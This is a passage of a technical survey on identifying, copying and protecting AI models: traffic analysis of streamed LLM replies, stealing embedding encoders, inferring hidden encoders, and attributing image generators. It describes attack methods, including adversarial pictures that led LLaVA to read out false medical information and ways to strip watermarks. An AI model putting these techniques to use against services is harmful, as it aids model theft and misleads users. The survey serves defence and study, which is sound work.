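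Internet delays badly blur this pattern. Between a server in Qatar and a client in Sweden, the average gaps grew to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, and the random variation was larger than the differences between models. Alhazbi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 36 features of message timing and size. On a score that combines precision and recall, they report 85% for ten proprietary models on a different day, 74% on a different network and 71% through a VPN.

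Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, got better results with 60,000 encrypted conversations. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time among 10 candidates and 92% among 20. It could tell apart two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen base, because further training had changed how one of them answered. When they knew the model, they could also use the traffic from its replies to identify which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as coding or summarising, with 67% accuracy.

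The models tested were open-weight and ran on the team's own servers, and the classifier always had the list of candidates. Adding instructions around the prompt lowered identification accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. A customer could use response timing as a clue to which model is answering, but moving the same model to new chips may make it look as if the provider has replaced it.

### Disguising the traffic

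McDonald and Bar Or began informing providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed message. The table compares this method with two alternatives, all three tested on GPT-4o mini.

| Fix | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
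|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The text appears in jumps |
| Adding fake messages at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The drops matter a great deal when the subject is rare, even though they look small. Before the fixes, the attack scored 93.4% against the Microsoft-hosted version of GPT-4o mini in the main experiment. At that level, finding a fifth of the relevant conversations among 10,000 times as many others would mean about 65 false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably makes the present attack impractical, though they found that classifiers kept improving with more training data.

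Sending several tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models they tried, for reasons they couldn't explain. But it isn't reliable on its own, because Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent more than four tokens per message and the classifier still scored 99% on them.

Pouryousef and colleagues found that they could identify a model from bursts alone (unbroken runs of messages in one direction) nearly as well as from all their measurements together. Disguising only message sizes or only timing may therefore still leave the model recognisable. They didn't test the padding that OpenAI and Microsoft use.

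Providers could remove most of the pattern by sending each reply in one piece. An eavesdropper would then see little more than the reply's total size and the wait before it. In Pouryousef and colleagues' data, total size identified the model only 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But users would have to wait for the whole reply before they could start reading.

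## Copying a feature encoder and finding it inside other services

Someone copying a feature encoder can train the copy to match the hundreds or thousands of numbers in each embedding, rather than the single answer a class label provides. They therefore have little need for side channels such as timing.

In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much access to embeddings helps a copier. They trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, built a classifier on top of it, and tried to copy the system from either its embeddings or its labels. When they queried it with CIFAR-10 pictures, the copy trained on embeddings agreed with the original on 78.5% of test pictures, and the copy trained on labels agreed on 71.2%. When they queried it with photographs of house numbers, agreement was 50.7% and 19.2%. Embeddings therefore helped more when the copier lacked the original's training data, which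 is the usual situation.

### Matching the embeddings

The copier trains a new encoder on the service's embeddings of a set of inputs $D$, minimising the average distance between the two encoders' outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big)$$

Here $f_t$ is the hidden encoder, $f_s$ is the copy and $d$ is a measure of distance. If the hidden encoder returns $(0.6, 0.8)$ for a picture and the copy returns $(0.8, 0.6)$, the straight-line distance is 0.28. Training adjusts the copy's weights to reduce this distance, which doesn't require any labels.

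Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, found a way to do this with few queries. A copy learns better if it also sees altered versions of each picture, for example flipped or in different colours, but asking the service to embed every version would be expensive. Developers train many image encoders to give a picture and its altered versions nearly the same embedding. The copier can therefore reuse the embedding of the original picture:

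$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(A(x))\big)$$

where $A(x)$ is a randomly altered version of $x$. The team minimised $\mathcal{L}_1 + 20\,\mathcal{L}_2$. With 5,250 pictures and 100 passes through them, this takes 5,250 queries, compared with 530,250 if the copier queried every altered version.

The researchers first copied three encoders of their own, using between 2,500 and 5,250 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They then trained classifiers on top of the originals and the copies for four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and road signs. The classifiers built on the copies were at least 98% as accurate as those built on the originals. On house numbers, one copy's classifier was right 73.5% of the time and the original's 57.0%, perhaps because the ImageNet pictures were more useful for that task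 than the original's training data. The two classifiers must have disagreed on at least 16.5% of the pictures, so this copy was not very faithful to the original.

The method also worked on encoders trained by other companies. OpenAI trained CLIP, which links pictures with captions, on 400 million captioned pictures, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours. Liu and colleagues trained their copy on 113,000 pictures in 54 hours with one processor, and it reached at least 93% of CLIP's accuracy on the four tasks. Copying the encoder that Clarifai sold as a service cost $16, while training and testing the four classifiers through the service cost $931.60. But the four tasks are fairly simple and don't test everything CLIP is used for, such as matching pictures with text.

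### Pushing different inputs apart

The basic objective treats each picture separately, so a copy can achieve a fairly low average distance by giving all pictures similar embeddings near the middle of the hidden encoder's range. Such a copy is bad at telling pictures apart. Cont-Steal, the method Sha and colleagues propose, penalises similar embeddings for different pictures.

For each picture $i$ in a batch, the copier makes two altered versions. The hidden encoder turns one into the embedding $t_i$, and the copy turns the other into $s_i$. The loss for that picture is

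$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,\, t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,\, t_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,\, s_k)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when $s_i$ moves towards $t_i$, and also when it moves away from both encoders' embeddings of other pictures.

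In a batch of two pictures with $\tau = 0.1$, if $s_1$ has a similarity of 0.9 to $t_1$ and 0.8 to each of the second picture's two embeddings, the loss is 0.55. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.002, although $s_1$ matches $t_1$ no better.

In one test, Sha and colleagues copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 by querying it with images from another dataset, STL10. A classifier built on the copy was 71.4% accurate with Cont-Steal and 45.7% accurate with the basic method. Cont-Steal's advantage was much smaller when the copier had the original training images. For one encoder, Cont-Steal raised agreement with the original by 5.5 percentage points with those images and by 20.7 points with STL10.

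### Copying commercial text encoders

Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied two commercial text-search encoders: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers, and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, which returns 1,024. They obtained embeddings for about 9 million search queries and web passages from MS MARCO, a public collection built from Bing searches, and trained BERT large, an open language model with 340 million parameters, to reproduce those embeddings. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and renting a graphics processor for 268 hours cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300.

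The table gives their search quality as a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a system chooses and orders its first ten results.

| Encoder and test | Original | Copy embeds the queries only | Copy embeds queries and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, searches in MS MARCO | 71.7 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI, 17 other collections | 52.5 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Cohere, searches in MS MARCO | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
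| Cohere, 17 other collections | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.1 |

On material unlike their training data, the copies kept about 89% of the originals' quality. The middle column shows a stricter test of fidelity, in which the copy embeds the queries and the original embeds the documents. The right documents can be found only if the two encoders place texts in nearly the same positions. The copy of Cohere's encoder passed this test almost perfectly. A customer could therefore embed its documents once through Cohere, then use the copy to embed every later query on its own computers, without paying Cohere or showing it the queries.

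Cohere's encoder was also easier to copy with less data. With 100,000 examples, the copy of Cohere's encoder scored 67.5 on MS MARCO searches and the copy of OpenAI's scored 59.4. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its encoder from a version of BERT, because Cohere had published a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) of the type BERT uses. They think OpenAI's encoder is probably not based on BERT, which fits the later timing evidence that the smaller model in the same family is a decoder-only transformer. They advise providers to start from a model that outsiders can't easily guess and to avoid publishing such clues. Cohere had also released its embeddings of MS MARCO, which would save a copier the $68.

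The contrastive objective did worse here than matching the direction of each embedding. With 100,000 examples from Cohere, matching gave an average score of 52.1 over six collections, while the contrastive objective gave 47.1 with one value of $\tau$ and 21.2 with another. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but the team suggests that pushing texts apart can hurt performance when many of them cover similar topics.

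Someone who only wants a good search tool seems to have less reason to make such a copy. Tamber and colleagues cite an encoder from Snowflake's Arctic-Embed family, which is free to download. It is based on the smaller BERT base and scored 55.1 on a standard search test, compared with OpenAI's reported 55.4. A copy is more useful to someone who already has documents embedded by the original encoder or wants to find inputs that mislead it.

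### Finding the encoder inside a classifier

Many companies build products on encoders that somebody else trained. They embed their own examples, train a small classifier on the embeddings, and sell access to its labels. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how an outsider can still identify the encoder in such a product, if that encoder is on a list of candidates.

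The method relies on the fact that two very different pictures can have nearly the same embedding under one encoder but not under others. A picture of random-looking noise might, to one particular encoder, resemble a photograph of a dog. A classifier built on that encoder will then probably give both pictures the same label. The outsider proceeds as follows:

1. List the candidate encoders and choose ten ordinary photographs.
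2. For each candidate and each photograph, start from random noise and change it gradually until the candidate gives it nearly the same embedding as the photograph. Do this five times, which makes 50 artificial pictures per candidate.
3. Send the photographs and the artificial pictures to the service.
4. Give each candidate a score: the share of its artificial pictures that get the same label as the photograph they imitate.
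5. Subtract the average score of all candidates from each candidate's score and divide by the standard deviation. If exactly one result exceeds 1.7, name that candidate. Otherwise name none.

Step 2 is by far the most expensive. An outsider who can only query a candidate can still estimate which way to change a picture by trying small changes in random directions. Fu and colleagues used 100 directions, two queries for each, and 100 rounds of changes. For 50 pictures, that is a million queries, or about $100 per candidate at typical prices. The service under investigation receives very few queries because 310 pictures are enough for six candidates.

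The team built 18 classification services from six encoders and three datasets. For a CIFAR-10 service that contained one version of the ResNet-34 encoder, that encoder scored 52%, another scored 2% and the other four scored 0. The final result for the right encoder was 2.04, well above the threshold. The method identified the right encoder for 16 of the 18 services and returned no match for the other two. Both of those services classified house numbers, and for one of them the true encoder had the lowest score of the six.

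But some of the successes rest on very little evidence. With six candidates, the result in step 5 can't exceed 2.04, and it reaches that value whenever one candidate is ahead and the other five are tied, no matter how small the lead. For a classifier of food pictures built on CLIP, one of CLIP's 50 artificial pictures got the matching label and none of the other candidates' pictures did. The result was 2.04, the same as in the CIFAR-10 example, which had 26 matches.

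The method can therefore name a wrong encoder when the right one isn't on the list. This happened in one of the six CIFAR-10 cases where Fu and colleagues removed the true encoder, although they write in their introduction that it never happens. The remaining scores in that case were 2%, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the result again depended on a single picture. Making more artificial pictures, or requiring a minimum score, would help prevent such errors. The outsider also needs at least five candidates, since with four the result can't exceed 1.5.

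The same approach worked on LLaVA, an open assistant that passes pictures through an encoder to a language model. The team asked LLaVA to rate how similar each artificial picture was to the photograph, instead of comparing labels. Among seven related candidates, the version of CLIP that LLaVA uses scored 0.73, and the others scored between 0.57 and 0.66. When the team removed that version from the list, the method selected none of the others.

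In all these tests, the service used the encoder exactly as its developer released it. Many companies train an encoder further on their own data, which would change its embeddings and probably weaken the match.

### What knowing the encoder adds to a copy

Someone who knows the encoder needs fewer resources to copy the product, because only the small classifier on top is still unknown. Fu and colleagues sent 50,000 ImageNet pictures to services built on a ResNet-50 encoder, collected the scores for all classes, and trained three kinds of copy on them. The table shows how often each copy was right on the service's own task.

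| Service | Copy built on the right encoder | Copy built on CLIP instead | Copy trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 91.5% | 77.4% | 19.4% |
| House numbers | 55.8% | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Food | 62.6% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The team reports that finding the encoder improves copying by a factor of 2 to 20. That figure compares the last column with the first, in which the copy is trained from scratch on unsuitable pictures. Few copiers would do that when good encoders are free to download. Compared with building on the wrong encoder, using the right one multiplies the copy's accuracy by between 1.2 (for CIFAR-10) and 6.5 (for house numbers). Fidelity also improves greatly. On CIFAR-10, the copy agreed with the service on 98.2% of test pictures when built on the right encoder, compared with 73.7% when built on CLIP.

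### Finding the encoder behind a search tool

An outsider can identify the encoder behind an embedding-based search tool from the documents the tool returns. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, assume that the tool searches a public collection and that its encoder is one of a known set of candidates. The outsider embeds the collection with each candidate, runs the same query on the tool and every candidate, and rules out any candidate that returns a different set of documents from the tool. The order of the results doesn't matter, and the outsider never sees the tool's embeddings or similarity scores.

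The team tested 13 open encoders on 7,400 passages from MS MARCO. When the tool returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions were each enough to tell all 13 apart. With five documents, 4,547 were. Odd queries worked better, and each of the 11 strings of random letters and 11 instructions (such as "Short answer only") tested separated all 13 encoders. No document matches such a query well, so the results depend heavily on the particular encoder.

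Many search tools pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer. In the team's tests on one such system, the language model generally refused to answer strings of random letters, but the system still displayed the retrieved documents. A second model that reorders the results before the system displays them didn't prevent identification either.

Outside the laboratory, the strict rule for eliminating candidates can rule out the right encoder, because even that encoder will return a different set if the tool splits its documents differently or has updated its collection. An outsider who stops as soon as one candidate is left may also name a wrong encoder if the right one was never on the list. More queries would probably rule out that candidate too.

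A tool can resist this method by returning only documents whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the odd queries worked, and at 0.6 the number of useful ordinary questions fell from 1,249 to 194. The effect on search quality depends on the encoder. A threshold of 0.75 left search quality unchanged with one encoder, but with another, searches found only 39% of the relevant documents instead of 97%. Hiding the retrieved documents would stop the method, but users could no longer check where an answer came from.

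Knowing the encoder also helps someone who has obtained stored embeddings recover the texts they were made from. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) examines this risk for commercial encoders.

### Shared encoders and shared weaknesses

A company that builds on a public encoder inherits the encoder's weaknesses. An attacker can download the encoder, alter a picture until its embedding resembles an unrelated picture's, and send the result to the company's product. Fu and colleagues did this with LLaVA after identifying its encoder. Their pictures looked like harmless mosaics to people but led LLaVA to read out false medical information.

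The language model behind the encoder offers little protection against altered pictures. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that such pictures affect the assistant mainly through the encoder. Two assistants with different language models can therefore share a weakness if they use the same encoder. Shared encoders are common. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open assistant, as users of CLIP ViT-L/14, while newer assistants such as Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use other encoders.

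Altered pictures vary widely in how often they still work on a different model. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), pictures aimed at CLIP worked about four times in five on the same encoder, but only 39% to 52% of the time on three others. Making the pictures with several open models helps when the target's encoder is unknown. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, pictures made with one open assistant succeeded around 15% of the time, compared with 41% for two and 45% for four.

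*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that pictures made on a single open model succeeded against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 about two thirds of the time. The test counted any sufficiently large mismatch between picture and caption as a success, which is easier to achieve than making the assistant describe one particular thing. For newer systems, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These examples show that such transfer is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

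Keeping the encoder's name secret is therefore a weak defence, since an outsider may be able to identify the encoder or attack the service successfully without knowing which one it uses. A company can instead change each incoming picture at random before encoding it, which disrupts the attacker's alterations. In tests by Malik and colleagues, strong random changes raised an ordinary assistant's performance on attacked pictures from near zero to about the level of assistants with hardened encoders. The attacker in those tests knew everything about the model except that the company would make these changes. An attacker who expected the changes could try to make alterations that survive them.

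### Making the embeddings harder to copy

The simplest defence is to return less exact embeddings. A provider can round the numbers, set all but the largest to zero, or add noise. When Liu and colleagues tested these defences against StolenEncoder, rounding made no difference. Zeroing the smaller numbers and adding specially designed noise made the copies worse, but only by making the original encoder worse for all its users.

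A copier can also undo part of the damage a defence does to the embeddings. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *BESA*, trained 128 encoders of their own on public pictures and applied each suspected defence to the outputs. On these before-and-after pairs, they trained one network to recognise which defence a provider uses and another to restore the original embeddings. They then restored the provider's embeddings before training a copy on them.

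For a CIFAR-10 encoder protected by noise, this cleaning raised the accuracy of a copy made with StolenEncoder's method from 62.3% to 78.6%. The largest gain in any test was 24.6 percentage points, on handwritten digits. On larger photographs, the same copying method gained only 5 to 8 points. The cleaning also helped somewhat against a defence it was not trained on. When the provider zeroed the smaller numbers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 61.8% to 69.1%.

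Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, propose adding noise mainly for customers who behave like copiers. Someone who sorts pictures of house numbers needs embeddings from a small region of the embedding space, whereas a copier needs them from all over it. Their system divides the space into buckets, so that similar embeddings usually fall into the same one, and tracks the share $c$ of all buckets that each customer has reached. It then adds random noise with standard deviation

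$$\sigma = \lambda \left( \left( \frac{\alpha}{\lambda} \right)^{c/\beta} - 1 \right)$$

The provider chooses $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$. A customer who reaches a share $\beta$ of the buckets gets noise of roughly $\alpha$, and a small $\lambda$ keeps the noise low until then. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the noise is about 0.001 for a customer who has reached 9% of the buckets and 0.07 at 45%. At 90% it is 5, which would swamp most embeddings.

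A copier could open many accounts and stay within a small region on each. To counter this, the system gives every account its own transformation, such as a different order of the numbers in the embedding. The embeddings within one account remain useful, but the copier has to work out how the accounts correspond before combining their embeddings. Dubiński and colleagues report that this takes extra queries and computation and still leaves the copy worse.

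The defence assumes that honest customers have narrow needs. That is reasonable for a customer training a single classifier, but a company running a general search engine has to embed texts on every subject. Tamber and colleagues' 9 million queries and passages could just as well have come from such a company. The provider would have to exempt large customers from the noise, and a copier could pose as one. BESA's tests used noise of a fixed strength, so they don't show whether a copier could remove B4B's noise.

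### Proving that an encoder is a copy

Other defences are meant to prove copying rather than prevent it. The provider adds a hidden pattern, called a watermark, to its embeddings so that copies trained on them learn it too. In the earliest schemes for text encoders, the provider secretly chooses some trigger words and shifts the embedding of any text that contains them towards a secret target. If it later suspects a rival, it sends texts with and without the trigger words to the rival's service and checks whether the embeddings of those with trigger words are unusually close to the target.

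Copiers can weaken such watermarks by looking for suspicious clusters in the embeddings and removing the direction these have in common. They can also paraphrase each text several times and average the embeddings, since most of the paraphrases will lack the trigger word. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) deals with both kinds of attack.

Newer schemes tie the watermark to a text's meaning, as in *From Essence to Defense* (2025), or to a region of the embedding space. But *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) warns that unmarked embeddings can lie close to a region's secret target by coincidence, so a provider could mistake an independent encoder for a copy. Using one target for all regions avoids this but can make the watermark easier to remove.

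A copier can also rotate all the embeddings before selling them. For example, the embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. After a quarter turn they become $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and their similarity is still 0.8. Searches return the same results, but a check that compares the embeddings with a secret target of $(1, 0)$ fails. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) proposes a test designed to work even after the embeddings are rotated, stretched or shifted.

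Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint doesn't require the provider to change its encoder or embeddings. *StegGuard* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains two small networks around the finished encoder. One hides a random string of bits in a picture without visibly changing it, and the other reads the bits back from the picture's embedding. To test a suspected copy, the provider sends it such pictures, reads the bits from the embeddings it returns and counts the errors. A copy should produce few errors, whereas an independently trained encoder should produce many. The team reports that the test still works after a thief has retrained or trimmed the encoder, added noise to its embeddings or shuffled the numbers in them.

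Both the trigger-word check and StegGuard require embeddings from the suspected service, so they can't examine a product that returns only labels or search results. An encoder's owner could test such a product with Fu and colleagues' method, including its own encoder among the candidates. The method works when a company uses an encoder unchanged, but a copy trained from embeddings has different weights, so pictures made to fool the original might not fool the copy in the same way.

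## What generated pictures reveal about an image generator

An image service that returns a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture for a written prompt gives outsiders about three million numbers, three colour values per pixel, which is far more than an embedding contains. Most of these numbers depend on the prompt and on chance, but a generator also leaves small regularities in all its pictures that outsiders can use to recognise it.

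### Where the traces come from

*How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) describes a common type of generator with the formula

$$x = D(C(p, n))$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $n$ is random noise. The process $C$ turns them into a compact version of the picture, and the decoder $D$ expands this into the pixels $x$. In a diffusion model, $C$ is a network that removes a little of the noise at each step. Because the noise is new for each picture, its effects average out over many pictures, while the effects of the networks' fixed weights remain.

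The decoder's enlargement steps, called upsampling, can leave a trace in the picture. Suppose a decoder doubles the length of a row of equal pixels, such as 10, 10, 10. It inserts a zero between neighbours, then replaces each number with a weighted sum of itself and the numbers on either side. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, every pixel comes out as 10. But training sets the weights, and if they are 0.5, 1 and 0.48, the inserted pixels come out as 9.8. The row then alternates between 10 and 9.8. This pattern is too faint to see but recurs throughout the picture.

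A Fourier transform makes such patterns easy to measure. It expresses a picture as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies represent broad areas of light and shade and high frequencies represent fine detail. A ripple that repeats every two pixels appears as a peak at the highest frequency.

In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) tested which image frequencies a classifier relies on to recognise 25 generators. Its accuracy fell from 98.9% to 46.1% when they removed the lower half of the frequency range, and to 13.8% when they removed the upper half. They also added the high frequencies of one generator's pictures to real photographs and to a plain grey field. The classifier named that generator more often as they increased the strength of the added frequencies.

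Texture measured directly in the pixels also distinguishes generators. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, used 38 texture measures, such as how often neighbouring pixels have particular pairs of brightness values. A small network given only these measures told four open-weight generators apart 99.8% of the time. People choosing between only two generators, with examples of each to look at, were right 62.6% of the time.

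These differences come from more than the decoder. When Peng and colleagues passed every picture through the same additional encoder and decoder, a classifier trained on the results still made no mistakes. The generators also differ in how they fill in details the prompt doesn't specify. FLUX.2 tends to produce warm backgrounds and Qwen-Image dark, green ones, and a classifier given only written descriptions of the backgrounds was right up to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Settings seem to matter much less. Changing the number of denoising steps, or how strongly the prompt guides them, left at least 99.7% of FLUX.2's pictures recognisable.

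### Inferring the design from pictures alone

In *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* (2021), Asnani, Yin and colleagues tried to work out how an unfamiliar generator was built. They collected 1,000 pictures from each of 116 generators. Most were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, mistakes for real ones. For each generator, the team recorded 15 properties of the architecture, such as the number of layers, and which of ten loss functions its developers had used. A loss function is the quantity a model is trained to minimise.

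The system has two networks. The first extracts a fingerprint from a picture. Nobody knows what the true fingerprint looks like, so this network was trained to meet four general requirements: the fingerprint should be faint, have little energy at low frequencies, have a lot at high frequencies, and have similar energy in the horizontal and vertical directions. The second network predicts the generator's design from the fingerprint. It estimates the typical properties of a group of similar generators, then how this generator differs from the group.

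The team trained the system on 104 generators and tested it on the other 12, repeating this with four different test sets. The baseline always guesses the average or the most common value.

| Prediction | System | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical properties: average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.149 | 0.164 |
| Other architectural properties: F1 score | 0.718 | 0.612 |
| Loss functions: F1 score | 0.813 | 0.751 |

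The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The system narrowly beat the baseline on all three measures. The generators had between 5 and 95 layers, so an error of 0.149 in the number of layers would mean being off by about 13. Asnani and colleagues suggested that practical use would require an error below 0.1 and an F1 score above 0.9, which the system didn't reach. None of the 116 generators was a diffusion model and the largest had 267 million parameters, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

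### Recognising current generators

Naming a generator from a list of candidates is much easier than inferring its design. The classifier built by Livne and colleagues cuts a picture into 64-by-64-pixel squares, scores every candidate on each square, and averages the scores. It was right 95.0% of the time on pictures of varied sizes, made from varied prompts by 27 generators, some of them commercial.

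When it made mistakes, it usually confused closely related generators. Grouping the generators by the similarity of their traces placed HiDream with the Flux models, whose encoder and decoder it reuses. A trace can therefore give outsiders a clue about which open-weight components a closed service uses.

Peng and colleagues also tested four current proprietary models: GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, Gemini Nano Banana 2.1, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro. Trained on only 157 pictures from each, their texture classifier identified the right model 98.3% of the time on 160 new pictures. Adding four open-weight generators as possible sources lowered accuracy only to 97.3%. The test used unaltered pictures from one configuration of each service, so it doesn't show how much of the trace comes from the model rather than the service's own processing, such as compression.

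These results are a problem for public rankings like the Text-to-Image Arena, where people vote on pictures from unnamed models. A voter with a trained classifier could find out which model made each picture and vote for their favourite model.

### Compression, cropping and unfamiliar subjects

Pictures on the internet have usually been compressed or resized, which removes fine detail. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on pictures from 31 generators, 14 of them commercial. The best method varies across the rows of its results table.

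| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.4% | 97.5% |
| Reduced to half size | 80.5% | 96.4% |
| Reduced to a quarter | 59.5% | 83.6% |
| JPEG compression, quality 65 | 45.8% | 96.1% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 36.3% | 83.8% |
| Strong blur | 19.4% | 89.0% |
| Unaltered, but with subjects absent from training | 45.6% | 71.3% |

When Livne and colleagues added compressed, blurred and resized copies of pictures to the training set, the classifier came to rely on lower frequencies. Its accuracy on pictures with the upper half of the frequency range removed rose from 13.8% to 83.3%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than a percentage point.

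Peng and colleagues found that a classifier can detect a generator's traces even in extremely damaged pictures if it trains on pictures damaged in the same way. When pictures were reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, the classifier identified which of the four open-weight generators had made them 99.2% of the time. At 2 by 2 pixels, where only four average colours remain, its accuracy was 84.7%. An investigator who finds a picture online seldom knows exactly how it has been altered, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy one could expect in practice.

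Cropping does less harm, because the trace is present throughout the picture. Livne and colleagues identified the right generator 91.9% of the time from a single 64-pixel square, 0.4% of a full-size picture.

For the last row of the table, which may be the most worrying for investigators, Mou and colleagues trained each method on one subject, such as cats, and tested it on others. The method that coped best with blur and compression dropped to 39.8%. Apparently it had learned how each generator draws a particular subject, as well as the traces that generator leaves in any picture. A varied training set should reduce this problem.

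### New models and new versions

As with encoders, the list of candidates may not include the generator that made a picture. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) addresses a version of this problem, in which the task is to identify pictures from one closed model, such as DALL·E 3, when other pictures come from unknown generators.

Livne and colleagues tried labeling a picture's generator as unknown whenever the classifier's confidence was low. They trained the classifier on pictures from 17 generators and set the threshold so that it accepted 95% of pictures from those generators. Among generators left out of training, it rejected 99% of pictures from Imagen 4 but only 3% of those from Midjourney 6 when the training set included Midjourney 7. The method can therefore fail to flag an unknown generator if the classifier was trained on another version of it.

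Refitting only the classifier's last layer took about two minutes and let it recognise ten new generators 85.1% of the time, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. However, these experiments compare separately named models rather than following one service through an unannounced update, so they don't show how reliably a customer would notice such a change.

### Copying an image generator

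Someone copying an image generator usually tries to match the whole range of pictures it produces. Comparing the copy with the original input by input, as one can with an encoder, rarely works because the service doesn't reveal the noise behind each picture, and the same prompt gives a different picture every time.

The usual measure of success is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features in two sets of pictures:

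$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. The FID is 0 for identical sets, but it can also be 0 for two sets with no picture in common.

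Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, copied GANs by training new ones on pictures the originals generated. About 50,000 pictures were enough for an acceptable copy. Using more brought the copy's output little closer to the real photographs the original was trained on, because a copy also learns the original's flaws. Adding some of those photographs to the copy's training set helped.

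A copy can also be a starting point for a generator of different pictures. Hu and Pang copied a GAN trained on more than three million pictures and then trained the copy further on classroom scenes. The retrained copy's FID from real classroom pictures was 16.47, compared with 20.34 for a generator trained from scratch.

Someone copying a current service collects pairs of prompts and pictures from it and often trains an open-weight diffusion model on them, as *RAPID* (2026) describes. This has become common practice, and the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists several public datasets collected this way, including GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M from an OpenAI model and Pico-Banana-400K from a Google one.

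*ShareGPT-4o-Image* (2025) collected 91,000 examples from GPT-4o and used them to train Janus-4o, starting from the open model Janus-Pro. Training took only six hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Janus-4o generated better pictures from text than Janus-Pro and could also edit existing pictures, which Janus-Pro couldn't do. This comparison doesn't show how close Janus-4o came to GPT-4o. A copy made this way also keeps many of the open model's components, so its pictures probably carry more traces of the open model than of the model it copies.

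Providers can limit how many pictures each customer gets. Hu and Pang also made copied generators worse by returning pictures that were more alike than usual, or by adding noise or compression. As with embeddings, these changes affect honest customers too.

### Adding a watermark from outside

A company that resells pictures from a closed generator may want to recognise them later. Most image watermarks require control over the starting noise, which image APIs typically don't offer. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, get around this by choosing among finished pictures:

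1. Request several pictures for the same prompt.
2. Use an encoder to give each picture a short binary code. The team trained theirs so that the code tends to survive compression and similar changes but differs between separate pictures from one prompt.
3. Use a secret key to assign each code a score between 0 and 1.
4. Return a picture whose code has a high score.

To check a picture later, the company computes the picture's code and looks up the score. Unmarked pictures have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, while marked ones tend to score high.

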